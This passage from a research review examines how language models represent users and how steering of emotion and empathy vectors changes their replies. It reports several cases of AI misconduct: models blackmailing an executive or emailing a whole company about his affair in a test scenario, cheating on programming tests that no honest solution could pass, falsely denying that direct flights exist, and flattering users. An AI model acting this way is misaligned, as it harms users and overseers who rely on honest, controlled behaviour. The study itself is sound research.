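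The researchers describe the fall as emotion that the reply did not preserve, which suggests that a good reply would. They grant that a calmer answer to fear or anger may suit a listener's role, and that their data can't distinguish this from a habit of using cheerful or neutral language. I think the listener's role deserves more weight than they give it. A furious user who gets a furious reply may feel less alone, but may also be closer to sending an email they will regret. Batson's point about concern applies here too, since a person can be moved by a friend's distress without sharing it. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary exchange with a wildly excited user, where "happy" was active in both the user's message and the assistant's reply, but "calm" only in the reply.

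As a measure of empathy, drift would penalize a reply that helped the angry user cool down, because that reply would have high drift. A reply that told them they were right to be livid and should get back at the other person would have low drift. The same problem occurs with pleasant emotions. One description labeled "hopeful" comes from a person about to enter a casino poker tournament who thinks they have a good chance. A reply that kept all of that hope would score as well aligned, but would also be the most likely to cost them money.

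Comparing the model's replies with people's would help interpret how it responds to furious users. Bollepally and colleagues name this comparison as a next step, and EmpatheticDialogues includes the human listeners' replies. If the human replies to fury were as calm as the model's, the drop in similarity would look like ordinary good listening. The comparison would help less with the poker player, because a friendly stranger might also have wished them luck.

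## Editing a model's representation of the user

Researchers can test whether a model uses its estimate of the user by changing the estimate inside the model, keeping the message the same, and comparing the replies. Most researchers who have done this edited estimates of lasting attributes, such as age or wealth, and measured whether the reply changed to match.

### Three effects to compare

Suppose a model warns people more strongly against buying a cryptocurrency when they have just lost a job, and a researcher wants to know whether the model's estimate of the user causes this. She sends two messages that end with the same question, "Should I put £10,000 into this coin?", but only one begins with "I lost my job today." A judge scores how strongly each reply warns against the purchase, from 0 to 10.

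Y(m, u) is the average score, where m is 1 if the message mentions the job loss and 0 if it doesn't. The value of u is 1 if the user representation has the value that the job-loss message produces, and 0 if it has the value that the plain message produces. Without editing, u always equals m. The researcher can create the two mixed cases by recording the representation in one run and writing it into the other. The scores in this table are invented.

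| | Representation from the plain message | Representation from the job-loss message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 4 | 6 |
| Job-loss message | 7 | 8 |

Three differences matter:

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 8 − 4 = 4

insertion effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 6 − 4 = 2

removal effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 8 − 7 = 1

An experiment on outputs alone measures the total effect. The insertion effect tests whether the representation is sufficient to strengthen the warning when the message doesn't mention a job. The removal effect tests whether the representation is necessary, meaning whether the warning weakens when the message mentions the job but the representation doesn't reflect it.

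In this example the model uses the representation, but the two tests give different estimates of how much. Insertion accounts for half of the total effect and removal for only a quarter. The words "I lost my job" also affect the reply by another route, which contributes 3 points on its own (7 − 4). The two routes partly duplicate each other, since their separate effects of 2 and 3 points add up to more than the total of 4, so removing one of them reduces the effect only a little.

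In a more extreme case, insertion could give 4 points and removal 0. The representation could then produce the whole warning, but the model wouldn't need it because the words alone would be enough. If insertion instead gave 0 and removal 4, the representation would matter only in combination with the words. The wording hypothesis predicts 0 for both insertion and removal.

### Steering the estimate of who the user is

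In an insertion test on LLaMa2Chat-13B, Chen and colleagues used their probes' weights as directions and added them to the residual stream at layers 20 to 29, with a strength (N) of 8. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so ten additions in similar directions can total about ten times the size of one, unless later layers counteract them.

For each of the four attributes, the test used 30 questions that different kinds of people might want answered differently. The model answered them with its estimate of the user set to different values, and GPT-4 judged which reply fitted which user. With the control probes, which read the last token before the reply, GPT-4's judgment matched the edit in 93% to 100% of cases. With the reading probes, which read the end of an appended sentence about the user, it matched in 80% to 93%. Guessing between two replies would match in about 50%.

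The edits clearly changed the replies, since even the lowest score is 24 out of 30 questions. The advantage of the control probes is less certain for any single attribute, because the gap between 80% and 93% is only four questions. Still, the probes that were better at reading the attribute were not better at changing the model's behavior.

GPT-4 scored how well a reply fitted the attribute, not whether the reply would benefit the user. A judge can match replies to users only if the replies differ recognizably, and stereotypes are easy to recognize. A model that gave poorer users shorter and less accurate answers could get a perfect score.

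In the Hawaii exchange, the edited model's reply fitted the attribute but harmed the user. After Chen and colleagues set the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, the model denied that there were any direct flights. A connecting flight may well be cheaper, which would suit someone short of money, but the reply takes away the user's choice between saving money and saving time.

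Under the benefit hypothesis, we would expect the model to mention both kinds of flight and perhaps put the cheaper one first. The approval hypothesis doesn't explain the reply well either, since few people would approve of it if they knew what the model had left out. The model seems to have produced the kind of answer it associates with a poorer person, and that answer included a false statement.

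However, this was a single exchange, and a strong push in any direction can make a model less accurate. Researchers could check this by pushing just as hard toward high status and in a random direction. If the direct flights disappeared only when pushing toward low status, the model's estimate of the user would be the likely cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues make this explanation more plausible, because they found that Claude Opus also gave some users worse answers after reading a biography, without any editing.

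Edits can also correct a model's estimate of the user. Where a stereotype had outweighed what a user had said about themselves, Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to push the activations back toward the stated identity. This is closer to care than most edits, since the model then relies on what the user said. But they measured which identity the model assumed, and a model can get the user's identity right and still give bad advice.

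Attributes can also matter when the user never states them. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) trained probes on four other open models, using prompts in which the user disclosed their demographics. The same probes then responded to names and occupations, roughly in line with census and workforce statistics. The study reports that these implicit estimates shape the models' career recommendations. If someone who has just been made redundant asks what to do next, such an estimate could steer them toward jobs that are common among people with similar names, whether or not those jobs suit their skills or needs.

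In the real chats, by contrast, differences in salary advice followed the topic of the conversation and hardly depended on the user's demographic group. Both findings can be true. The model's estimate of the user may change the reply when a cue or an edit makes it strong, but make little difference in an ordinary conversation, where it is weak or often wrong.

### Comparing the edit with the words

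Editing a representation at an arbitrary strength shows how it can affect a model's replies, but not how much it normally affects them. In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues compared the two. They first used probes to measure how a user's attributes in the conversation affect the model's internal representation. They then edited the activations to measure how changes to that representation affect the reply.

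They repeated the edits on 120 user requests and report that editing the representation had the same effect on the output as giving the model the information in the prompt, so the insertion effect was about as large as the total effect. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the evidence for a user model is consistent across several open-weight chatbots (models whose weights anyone can download). The earlier steering results came from only one chatbot.

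The researchers also gradually raised a model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, and the prices of the items it suggested changed in increments. This is better evidence than a single large change, because an edit that merely disturbed the model could make its suggestions odd but would be unlikely to change prices step by step as its strength increased.

Chen and colleagues call this a causal mediation analysis, and conclude that the user model plays a causal role in the replies. Their evidence supports this in the sense that changing the representation is enough to change the reply. But most of the message's effect on the reply could still bypass the representation. Suppose a user writes, "I'm on a tight budget, which coat should I buy?" The word "budget" is enough to make cheap coats more likely, whatever the model has estimated about the person. To find out how much the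 estimate contributes, researchers would have to leave that sentence in the prompt, hold the representation at its value for a user who hasn't mentioned money, and check whether the suggested prices rise.

Whether the two effects match also depends on the strength of the edit. If researchers increase the strength until the edited replies resemble the prompted ones, the match results from their choice of strength. A match is more informative if they choose the strength using some requests and find that it also produces a match on others.

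The price result is the first in this section in which the adaptation plausibly helps the user, because someone with little money usually needs to spend less. But if a person with a low income needs a winter coat for working outdoors all day, a cheap coat that lets in the rain is a worse purchase than a more expensive one that lasts. A model that recommends cheaper products to anyone it represents as poor would overlook needs like this.

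### A decoder that answers questions about the model's assumptions

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organization, trained a second language model, which they call a decoder, rather than a separate probe for each attribute. The decoder takes another model's activations and answers questions about them in words, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user.

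They judged the decoder against the model's "revealed belief", meaning the assumption about the user that shows in the model's later answers. If a model tells someone who asks where to renew a driver's license to go to an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan, whether or not that is true. To extract these beliefs, the researchers sampled replies to such questions and had GPT-4.1-mini pick the attribute that each reply seemed to assume. They then set two requirements for a user representation:

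- **Consistency:** what the decoder reads from the activations should match the belief that the model reveals in its behavior.
- **Control:** if researchers edit the activations so that the decoder's answer changes, the model's behavior should change in the same way.

The decoder follows a method from *LatentQA* by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), who fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. Choi and colleagues started with a copy of the model they were studying, Llama-3.1 8B or 70B. They inserted the studied model's activations into the copy at a run of placeholder tokens, added a question, and trained the copy to answer correctly.

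For training data, the researchers wrote prompts about 80 kinds of attribute, each with 3 to 20 possible values. In one, a hidden instruction states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder received only the activations on the user's question, so it couldn't take the attribute directly from the instruction. The researchers kept only the prompts for which the reply revealed the intended attribute. For the 8B model, they kept 78,964 of 399,232, or about one in five. Many of the rest were probably poor prompts, but the low rate suggests that a model can often receive a fact about the user without revealing it in its reply.

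The researchers also tested the decoder on real conversations. The 8B decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real genders did. This supports Holmov and colleagues' choice to train probes on what the model believes about the user rather than on the facts.

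#### Editing through the decoder

To change the model's representation of a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, the researchers wrote ten question-and-answer pairs that assumed the user lived in Lebanon. One question was "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" They then calculated how each number in the activations should change to make the decoder more likely to give those answers, and took 20 small steps in that direction. They put the edited activations back into the model and looked at its reply. Steering with a probe uses a single direction chosen in advance, whereas this method uses the decoder to find the edit.

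Editing the activations through a decoder that read all the layers at once could steer the 8B model to most of the target attributes. A decoder limited to layer 15 read attributes about as well, but editing through it moved the decoder's own answers to the target while changing the model's behavior much less. The edits changed what the decoder read, but little of what the model went on to use.

Other comparisons also found that better reading did not always mean better control. A decoder trained on the original data from Pan and colleagues read attributes from users' self-descriptions almost perfectly, but was significantly worse than the main decoder at changing the model's behavior. A decoder trained on the unfiltered prompts was worse at reading than the main decoder but controlled the model almost as well.

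The edits at layer 15 may have had less effect because information about the user exists in many places. By that layer, attention has already copied some of it to later tokens, and the edits leave those copies in place. Attempts to remove a representation have the same problem, because the model can attend to the user's message again each time it generates a token.

#### Editing individual neurons

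An edit made through a decoder might exploit quirks of that decoder, so Choi and colleagues also edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward blocks) most influenced the model's assumption about a user's country. They hand-picked 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

In one example, the user says they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew and asks the model to write a Wikipedia information box about them. The researchers changed the selected neurons while the model processed the user's message, setting them to between a tenth and nine tenths of an extreme value from a large collection of web text. They measured which country the model would put in the box. As they set the neurons for France closer to the extreme value, the model became more likely to write "France".

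The decoder's answers followed the change reasonably closely, although it had not been trained on edits of this kind. This time, the decoder that read only layer 15 did as well as the one that read every layer. The agreement between the decoder's answers and the neuron edits is stronger evidence than the edits made through the decoder, because the researchers found the neurons by a separate method. But this evidence covers only three countries in a small model, and the test is almost a direct question about the attribute, so the result does not yet show how the estimate affects advice.

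#### The paranoid user

The study's summary opens with the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. This example is the closest to caring responses, but the experiments don't include it. The self-descriptions used to test control covered gender, country, occupation and religion.

Editing a model's estimate of whether a user is paranoid would be harder to interpret than editing its estimate of the user's country. If a user writes that the neighbors are listening through the walls, and a researcher changes the estimate from "paranoid" to "not paranoid", the model might answer more calmly, or it might treat the fear as well founded and recommend ways to catch the neighbors. Leaving the estimate unchanged wouldn't guarantee a good reply either, since the model could use it to reassure the user or to say what a frightened person expects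 to hear. The researcher would have to decide separately which reply was better for the user.

By Choi and colleagues' measure of control, an edit from Switzerland to Lebanon succeeds if the model's answers then assume Lebanon, even though this makes them worse for a user who really lives in Switzerland. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that passing both of their tests doesn't prove they have found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined. They mainly want to predict the model's behavior, including after an edit.

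### Removing or swapping what the model registers about feelings

To study caring responses, the most useful edit would remove the model's estimate of the user's distress and leave the user's message unchanged. The closest experiments each change something slightly different or measure something else.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one test, the researchers copied activations from a passage about rage into the model as it processed a passage about grief. Every such transfer moved the model's prediction toward the source emotion in all three models for which the paper plots results, a higher success rate than for transfers within a single set of passages. The researchers conclude that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is present, not information about which emotion it is.

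That conclusion is tentative. If the model already interprets a passage as grief, its interpretation has less room to shift toward grief, which could lower the success rate when the two emotions are the same. One comparison also used only eight pairs. But if the study is right, inserting "distress" into a conversation may only make the model treat the conversation as emotional. The model might then become gentler with someone who is overjoyed.

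*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) switched off parts of a model and added signals to them to test whether those parts were necessary and sufficient for the emotion the model expresses. The results therefore concern the model's representation of its reply rather than of the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* studies the user, described in terms of knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, but it measures whether the model refuses a request, and a refusal may protect a distressed person or leave them without help.

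*The Pain Axis* (2026) contains a thorough removal test, although it concerns expressions of the model's own distress. For a direction d of length 1, removing it from an activation x means computing

x − (x · d) d

which leaves x with no component along d and everything else as it was. The researchers went further and applied this operation to every matrix in the model that writes to the residual stream, so that the model could no longer write along that direction at any layer or token. This deals with the problem of leftover copies. They also removed whole groups of directions, in case one was not enough, and compared the results with removing random ones.

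They warn that finding no change would mean little, because their models show no distress on neutral prompts even before the removal. A test on user distress would avoid this problem, since most assistants do respond to "I lost my job today" with sympathy and caution. But if a model is equally warm to everyone, its sympathy would remain after the removal, and the researcher might conclude that the user's distress doesn't affect the model's response, even if the advice had changed.

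The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the other speaker's emotion are the most obvious target for such an edit, but they mix the user's feeling with the listener's reaction. If the three reactions closest to the vector for an angry person ("sorry", "guilty" and "docile") were orthogonal, they would account for about 35% of its squared length, which is the sum of their squared cosine similarities with it (0.36² + 0.34² + 0.33²). The true share is probably lower, because "sorry" and "guilty" must overlap. A researcher could subtract these three reactions and edit with what remains, though other reactions might still be mixed in.

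*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) studied a model without editing it, relating its replies to its own estimate of the user's distress across 3,170 turns of simulated conversation. When the estimate was higher, the model affirmed and reassured the user more, and offered less explanation and fewer coping skills. It also referred people to other sources of help more often, with a difference of 8.7 percentage points between distress levels. The rate of plain advice did not change significantly.

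We would expect this pattern if the estimate shapes the reply, but it is only a correlation, as noted in the study. The messages that led to a high estimate also contained different words, which could have produced the reassurance directly. Whether the shift is helpful depends on the person. Someone who has just been made redundant may want comfort today but will also need to know how to claim benefits.

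### Why a successful edit can mislead

Steering can put a model into a state that no message would produce. A push repeated over ten layers may take an activation far outside its normal range, and the reply is then weak evidence of how the model treats real users. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the edited value stays within the range that ordinary messages produce. Patching is safer because it copies values from a real run, although the combination of a cheerful message and a representation of a desperate user may still be new to the model. Removal can also produce an unusual state. If most messages have a value of 3 along the distress direction, setting it to 0 makes the model represent the user as unusually untroubled rather than neutral.

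An edit that is too strong can also make the score misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an assistant could blackmail an executive about his affair. When they pushed strongly against the "calm" vector, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing him. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate could have thought the model was behaving better.

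A vector can also change more than its label suggests. The word-count objection to Chen and colleagues' probes applies to their steering too, since a vector for low status may also make the model more likely to talk about buses and bargains. In that case, adding it would lower the suggested prices and make the replies look suited to a poor user, even if the model had no estimate of the user's income.

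Building the vector from examples that differ in only one respect reduces this problem. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* did this for expressed emotions. For each combination of scenario and event, the researchers recorded activations for six emotions and subtracted their average from each, which cancels whatever the situation contributes. For socioeconomic status, the equivalent would be pairs of users who ask about the same things in the same style but differ in what they can afford.

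Editing a model's estimate of the user along a single vector, even a clean one, may change only part of that estimate, because *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* found that models encode a type of user in several directions at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined directions for the assistant's own character traits and concluded that they are more useful for studying how a model's behavior is organized than for controlling it.

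Most of the user edits described here test whether changing the representation is enough to change the reply. A model that makes inexpensive suggestions when researchers insert "low status" could still rely entirely on the user's words in ordinary use. Removal tests can miss the representation's contribution, because a model with two ways of producing the same reply may show no change when it loses one. Measuring how much the user representation contributes therefore requires both tests on the same messages.

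### Whether the edited reply is better for the user

These experiments measured whether a reply fitted a type of person, how much its advice would cost to follow, which country it assumed, which emotion the model recognized, or whether the model refused. None measured whether an edit made the reply better for the user.

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an adaptation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The Hawaii reply fails this test, because a user who knew about the direct flights would object to the model denying that they exist. Suggesting cheaper coats to someone short of money would usually pass. This rule is better than asking whether users liked the reply, since people often like replies that leave out bad news.

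The rule is less reliable for people in distress. Darwall's depressed man could know every relevant fact and still not endorse a reply encouraging him to spend the evening with friends, though it might be good for him. A reply that helped an informed gambler place one more bet would also satisfy the rule.

A more direct test would compare the model's advice with that of an independent financial adviser who knows the user's savings, rent and debts. The researcher would use the two versions of the redundancy message in which the "coin" is either a new cryptocurrency or an insured savings account. The adviser would presumably warn against the cryptocurrency and approve of the savings account. The researcher would then edit the model's estimate of the user's distress up and down without changing the text.

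If the model uses its estimate of the user's distress for the user's good, raising the estimate should strengthen the warning about the cryptocurrency without creating one about the savings account. Lowering it should weaken the cryptocurrency warning somewhat, since a calmer person is less likely to buy rashly. If the estimate affects only the tone, the replies in both versions should become gentler or brisker while the advice stays the same. If the model uses distress as a sign that the user needs to hear a yes, raising the estimate should make it more encouraging about the cryptocurrency. The edit would then show that the user's distress affects the reply, but that the effect makes the reply worse.

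## Editing the warmth of the reply

Researchers can edit how warmly a model replies instead of how it represents the user. With the redundancy message, raising the model's estimate of the user's distress might make the reply gentler because the model treats the user as more upset. Adding a warmth vector while the model writes should make the reply gentler whoever is asking. This second edit acts on the reply representation, the last link between message and reply, so it can show how warmth affects advice when the model's representation of the user stays the same.

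The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues mostly reflect the emotions of whoever is speaking, so it matters where researchers add them. Adding the "loving" vector to the assistant's words makes the assistant loving, but adding it to the user's words could make the model represent the user as loving, which would change the user representation that the experiment was meant to leave alone.

### Affection and agreement

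Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors in scenarios where the assistant could keep to its position or give in to the user. They scored the replies separately for sycophancy and for harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector raised sycophancy, while subtracting any of them lowered it but raised harshness.

Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made the replies harsher, but the effect on sycophancy varied with how strongly they were added. So harshness isn't simply the opposite of sycophancy. A harsh reply could scold the redundancy user for being careless and still call the coin a reasonable bet.

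In one conversation, the user had painted a flood six months before it happened and a particular person before meeting them. The user believed the paintings predicted events and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely doubted the belief. It asked how many paintings had not come true, pointed out that floods happen regularly somewhere, and suggested painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. It also called the fear real and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety.

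With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, the model called the experience deeply meaningful, told the painter not to fear this "gift", and recommended painting sunrises and mended hearts as well as disasters. It gave the painter no reason to doubt the belief. With "loving" subtracted at the same strength, the model made much the same case as in the unsteered reply, but more bluntly, and it no longer mentioned the painter's fear or suggested talking to anyone.

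The blunt reply was accurate, but it probably helped less than the unsteered one, because the painter had written about being scared. Some of the benefit of the unsteered reply came from its warmth.

Subtracting "calm" at a strength of 0.1 produced a reply with swearing and capital letters. It told the painter that they were having a breakdown and had to see a psychiatrist immediately, and described them as far more disturbed than the unsteered reply had. Editing the assistant's emotion can apparently also change the model's assessment of the user.

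A strength of 0.1 means that the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation, which is a large dose of warmth. In the unedited model, the average reading for "loving" just before a reply was a cosine similarity of 0.033. Adding a vector of length 0.1 in that direction to an activation of length 1 raises the reading to

(0.033 + 0.1) / √(1 + 0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.033) ≈ 0.13,

or about four times the average, if the edit and the reading concern the same layer. The warm reply to the painter therefore shows what happens when warmth goes well beyond its usual level. Ordinary variations in warmth may affect the model's honesty much less.

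Warmth could weaken doubt by making certain words less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which tokens each vector makes more or less likely if the model converts it directly into word probabilities. The "loving" vector favors "treasure", "loved" and a heart symbol. The tokens it suppresses most include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which can express doubt about a claim.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar explanation, lexical mediation, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They steered three open models along two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from low to high intensity, and could raise or lower both sycophancy and refusals. They suggest that words of refusal and words of compliance lie in different regions of this emotional space, so steering directly changes the probability of those words. If so, a model might still represent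 the painter's claim as false while writing a reply that accepts it.

The effect of an emotion also depends on the situation. In the scenario where an assistant could blackmail an executive, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22% of trials without steering. Adding the "calm" vector at a strength of 0.05 reduced the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. Adding the same vector also made the model too agreeable toward mistaken users, so neither more calm nor less calm always means more care.

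### Directions for empathy

Other researchers have looked for a direction for empathy itself. What they found depends heavily on what they counted as empathy.

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as the willingness to put a task aside to meet someone's need. Two commercial models wrote 50 pairs of texts about game scenarios in which finishing the task conflicts with helping. In each pair, one text came from a prompt that put human well-being first and the other from a prompt that put efficiency first. Cadile computed the empathy direction from 35 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15. In three small open models, it separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at the best layer (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance).

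This test was fairly easy. Cadile chose the layer that scored highest on those same 15 pairs. About one in twenty of 100 random directions also scored above 0.857, which suggests that the two kinds of text differ in many ways. The direction still worked after Cadile deleted 41 empathy-related words from the texts, but the words about points and efficiency presumably remained, and there was no text baseline.

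Cadile suspects that the direction measures "absence of task focus" instead of empathy, because even the most empathic replies in a further test scored below zero. That is weak evidence, since zero has no special meaning on this scale. A better reason for the suspicion is that one set of prompts asked for efficiency and the other didn't, so any direction that separates them will partly reflect attention to the task.

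Cadile then added the direction to the models as they responded to three of the scenarios. In one, a player who is collecting coins sees someone harassing another person. Qwen2.5-7B noted the harassment and went on collecting when steered away from empathy, but wrote that it could not ignore someone in distress and would intervene when steered toward it. By Cadile's count, steering succeeded in 65.3% of tests on Qwen and 61.7% on Phi-3-mini, and both models stayed almost entirely coherent even at the highest strengths. Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, became more empathic in 94.4% of tests, but when Cadile steered it away from empathy, some of its replies were empty and others repeated the word "move".

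In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded in only 50% of tests on Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile sees this as a sign that models resist manipulation when safety is at stake. But all three models already scored high on empathy in that scenario, so steering toward empathy had little room to show an effect.

Unlike the painter experiment, this one changed what the model chose to do as well as how it sounded, which makes it relevant to care. But every scenario contained somebody in need, so a vector that only made the model drop its task would also have looked compassionate. A scenario in which the player sees nobody in trouble would help to distinguish compassion from dropping the task.

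Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, studied ordinary conversation. They looked for the best place to edit Llama-3.1-8B by comparing fitting and unfitting reactions to bad news, such as "devastating" after a flood and "fine" after a child's death. They chose layers 2 and 3 and the last 15 tokens of the prompt. They then built a vector from supportive and neutral messages and tested it on 11,002 text-message dialogues.

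One of their main measures was how positive the replies were, which their own examples show is a poor measure of empathy. "Devastating" is a fitting reaction to a flood, but it is negative, so a reply that called the news wonderful would score higher.

Most of the measured gains were small or hard to attribute to the vector. When the aim was emotional support, the sentiment score of single replies rose by 0.014, and a score based on words associated with empathy rose by 0.011. In longer conversations, about 78% of replies were positive, compared with 33% in the baseline, but that 78% was the same whether or not the researchers steered the model.

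Human judgments were more favorable. Three annotators gave steered single replies an average of 3.50 out of 5 for emotional quality, against 2.38 for unsteered ones. However, each group contained only 10 to 46 replies. Chebrolu and colleagues highlight significant differences from a model instructed to be empathetic and from a cruder kind of steering at every layer and token, but not from the unsteered model.

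The study's low-scoring replies are the most useful for understanding care. In one exchange, a person who was asked who they were going sledding with answered "My roommates". The steered model replied that it was so happy to hear that and that the person had grown up to be amazing. The researchers conclude that a fixed vector encodes a behavior's direction but not whether the behavior is appropriate.

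Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathy into three parts using EPITOME, a scheme developed from replies in online peer support. "Emotional reactions" acknowledge the other person's feelings, "interpretations" show an understanding of the situation, and "explorations" invite the person to say more. For each part, the researchers built a vector from 100 replies that showed it and 100 that did not. They added the vectors one at a time at layer 15 of three open models and had the models answer 200 posts from people seeking support. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each part.

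Each of the three vectors raised the score it was meant to raise, but also changed the other scores. The table shows the average changes after adding the vector for emotional reactions, the closest of the three to a warmth vector.

| Model | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.080 | −0.150 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.115 |
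| Mistral-7B | +0.120 | −0.080 | −0.010 |

Llama lost more in shown understanding than it gained in emotional acknowledgment. In all three models, the vectors for these two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.25 and −0.32. In the redundancy case, the reply could gain an "I'm so sorry" but lose the sentence saying that the user may need this money for rent. The user might find this reply kinder, but it would show less of the attention to a particular person that Noddings considers essential to caring.

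Using the same scheme, Jisun similarly found that adding a direction for emotional warmth raised the warmth score and lowered the interpretation score in Qwen and Llama. The two studies therefore agree about Llama, but their evidence isn't independent because both used classifiers trained on EPITOME data. Ha and colleagues also warn that their interpretation classifier gives almost all-or-nothing scores. When GPT-5-mini rescored the replies, its scores confirmed the general pattern for emotional reactions and explorations but showed little effect from adding the interpretation vector.

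None of this shows that people would notice the changes. Ha and colleagues used no human raters. Jisun recruited six volunteers, but on test pairs with known answers about warmth they chose correctly only 23 times out of 42, close to chance, so their opinions of the steered replies are not reliable evidence. Ha and colleagues removed posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm, because such posts tend to trigger refusals or standard safety messages. Their results therefore leave out the people for whom the balance between warmth and other help matters most.

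Their study also suggests that a warm tone has many internal causes. Telling Llama to answer as a cynical person lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.55, far more than a moderate push along the vector did. But across the roles they tried in the three models, the three vectors accounted for only about 3% of the squared size of the change in activations. If researchers removed one warmth direction and the reply was still warm, they could not conclude that the warmth came from concern.

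### What it means that warmth can be moved

Researchers can change the internal causes of a model's warm tone without considering what is good for the user. In one example, making the model more loving did not make a painter's belief any more plausible. In another, a user who went sledding with roommates did not need to be congratulated on having grown up.

Tone and judgment also seem to be partly separate inside the model. After Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "loving" vector, the reply kept its arguments against the painter's belief. An emotion vector can also change behavior without changing tone. In one programming task whose tests no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated in 30% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, although nothing in the text looked desperate.

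But because the added vector overrides whatever normally sets the tone, these results are compatible with the state, approval and benefit hypotheses alike.

People's warmth can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's good. A few glasses of wine may lead a kind person to praise a friend's terrible business plan. We would say that the wine impaired the judgment that usually keeps the person's kindness honest, not that their sober kindness has no connection to the friend's good.

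### Whether care lies in how a model regulates warmth

A defender of the benefit hypothesis can say the same about language models. On this view, care lies in how the model balances warmth against other considerations, such as truth and danger, rather than in a warmth direction. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend a similar goal for training, in which the model disagrees honestly but warmly, as a trusted advisor would.

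The unsteered reply to the painter fits this description, and so does another of their examples. In it, a user wrote jumbled technical phrases, such as a complaint about an algorithm returning blue values. The "afraid" vector was active while the model reasoned about whether the user might be confused or unwell. The "loving" vector was mostly inactive, but rose on passages about being patient and helpful while staying honest that the request was unclear. These readings are only correlations, but they show warmth varying with the content of the reply.

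Models may also regulate warmth that researchers add. In Jisun's experiment, nearly all the increase in warmth came from replies to emotional messages rather than neutral ones, which suggests that the model's interpretation of the situation still affected the outcome. However, there were only ten neutral prompts, and the sledding example shows that a model doesn't always limit added warmth when the situation doesn't call for it.

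Researchers cannot establish why a model's reply was warm by asking the model. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a direction for pain to the activations of open models and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could detect it in the activations and adding the direction made the model much more likely to delete a user's photographs. The study concerns pain, not warmth, but it gives us reason to distrust a model's claim that its reply came from concern, or that nothing lay behind it.

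A better test would compare a user who is wrong with one who is right. Suppose that a second painter writes, "I painted cracks in the bridge near my house months before engineers closed it. I think I noticed the damage early." This painter is probably right and deserves agreement. Researchers could then calculate

discrimination = agreement when the user is right − agreement when the user is wrong

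at several strengths of "loving". As an invented example, an unsteered model might agree with the bridge painter in 90% of replies and the disaster painter in 10%, for a discrimination of 80 points. If adding "loving" changed these figures to 95% and 60%, discrimination would fall to 35 points, and the extra warmth would have damaged the model's judgment. If discrimination stayed at 80 while the tone became kinder, warmth and honesty would be compatible at that strength.

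Evaluations need both users who are right and users who are wrong, because a model can become less sycophantic simply by disagreeing more. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced agreement with correct statements. The model's activations distinguished sycophantic agreement from agreement with correct statements, but the steering direction affected both equally.

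There may be ways to increase doubt without reducing warmth. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested persona vectors as a way to reduce sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubting or scrutinizing personas achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a vector built for the purpose, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. The persona vectors also pointed in largely different directions from the sycophancy vector. Adding a scrutiny vector to "loving" would test whether the painter could get a reply that was both affectionate and firm.

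A model that is accurate but indifferent to the user could still show high discrimination. To look for care, researchers could vary how much the user stands to lose. Suppose the disaster painter plans to bet £20 on the next prediction in one version of the message and £20,000 in the other. The belief is equally false in both, and the wording is almost the same. For each version, researchers would add "loving" in small steps and note the strength at which the model stops warning against the bet.

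If the model weighs warmth against the user's good, its warning should survive a stronger warmth edit when £20,000 is at stake than when the stakes are low. If warmth only makes words of doubt less likely, as in lexical mediation, there is no obvious reason for the strength at which warnings fade to depend on the stakes. A model could also have learned that large sums usually come with warnings, so the researchers would need a version in which the sum is large but the painter risks nothing, such as a £20,000 bet with a full refund.

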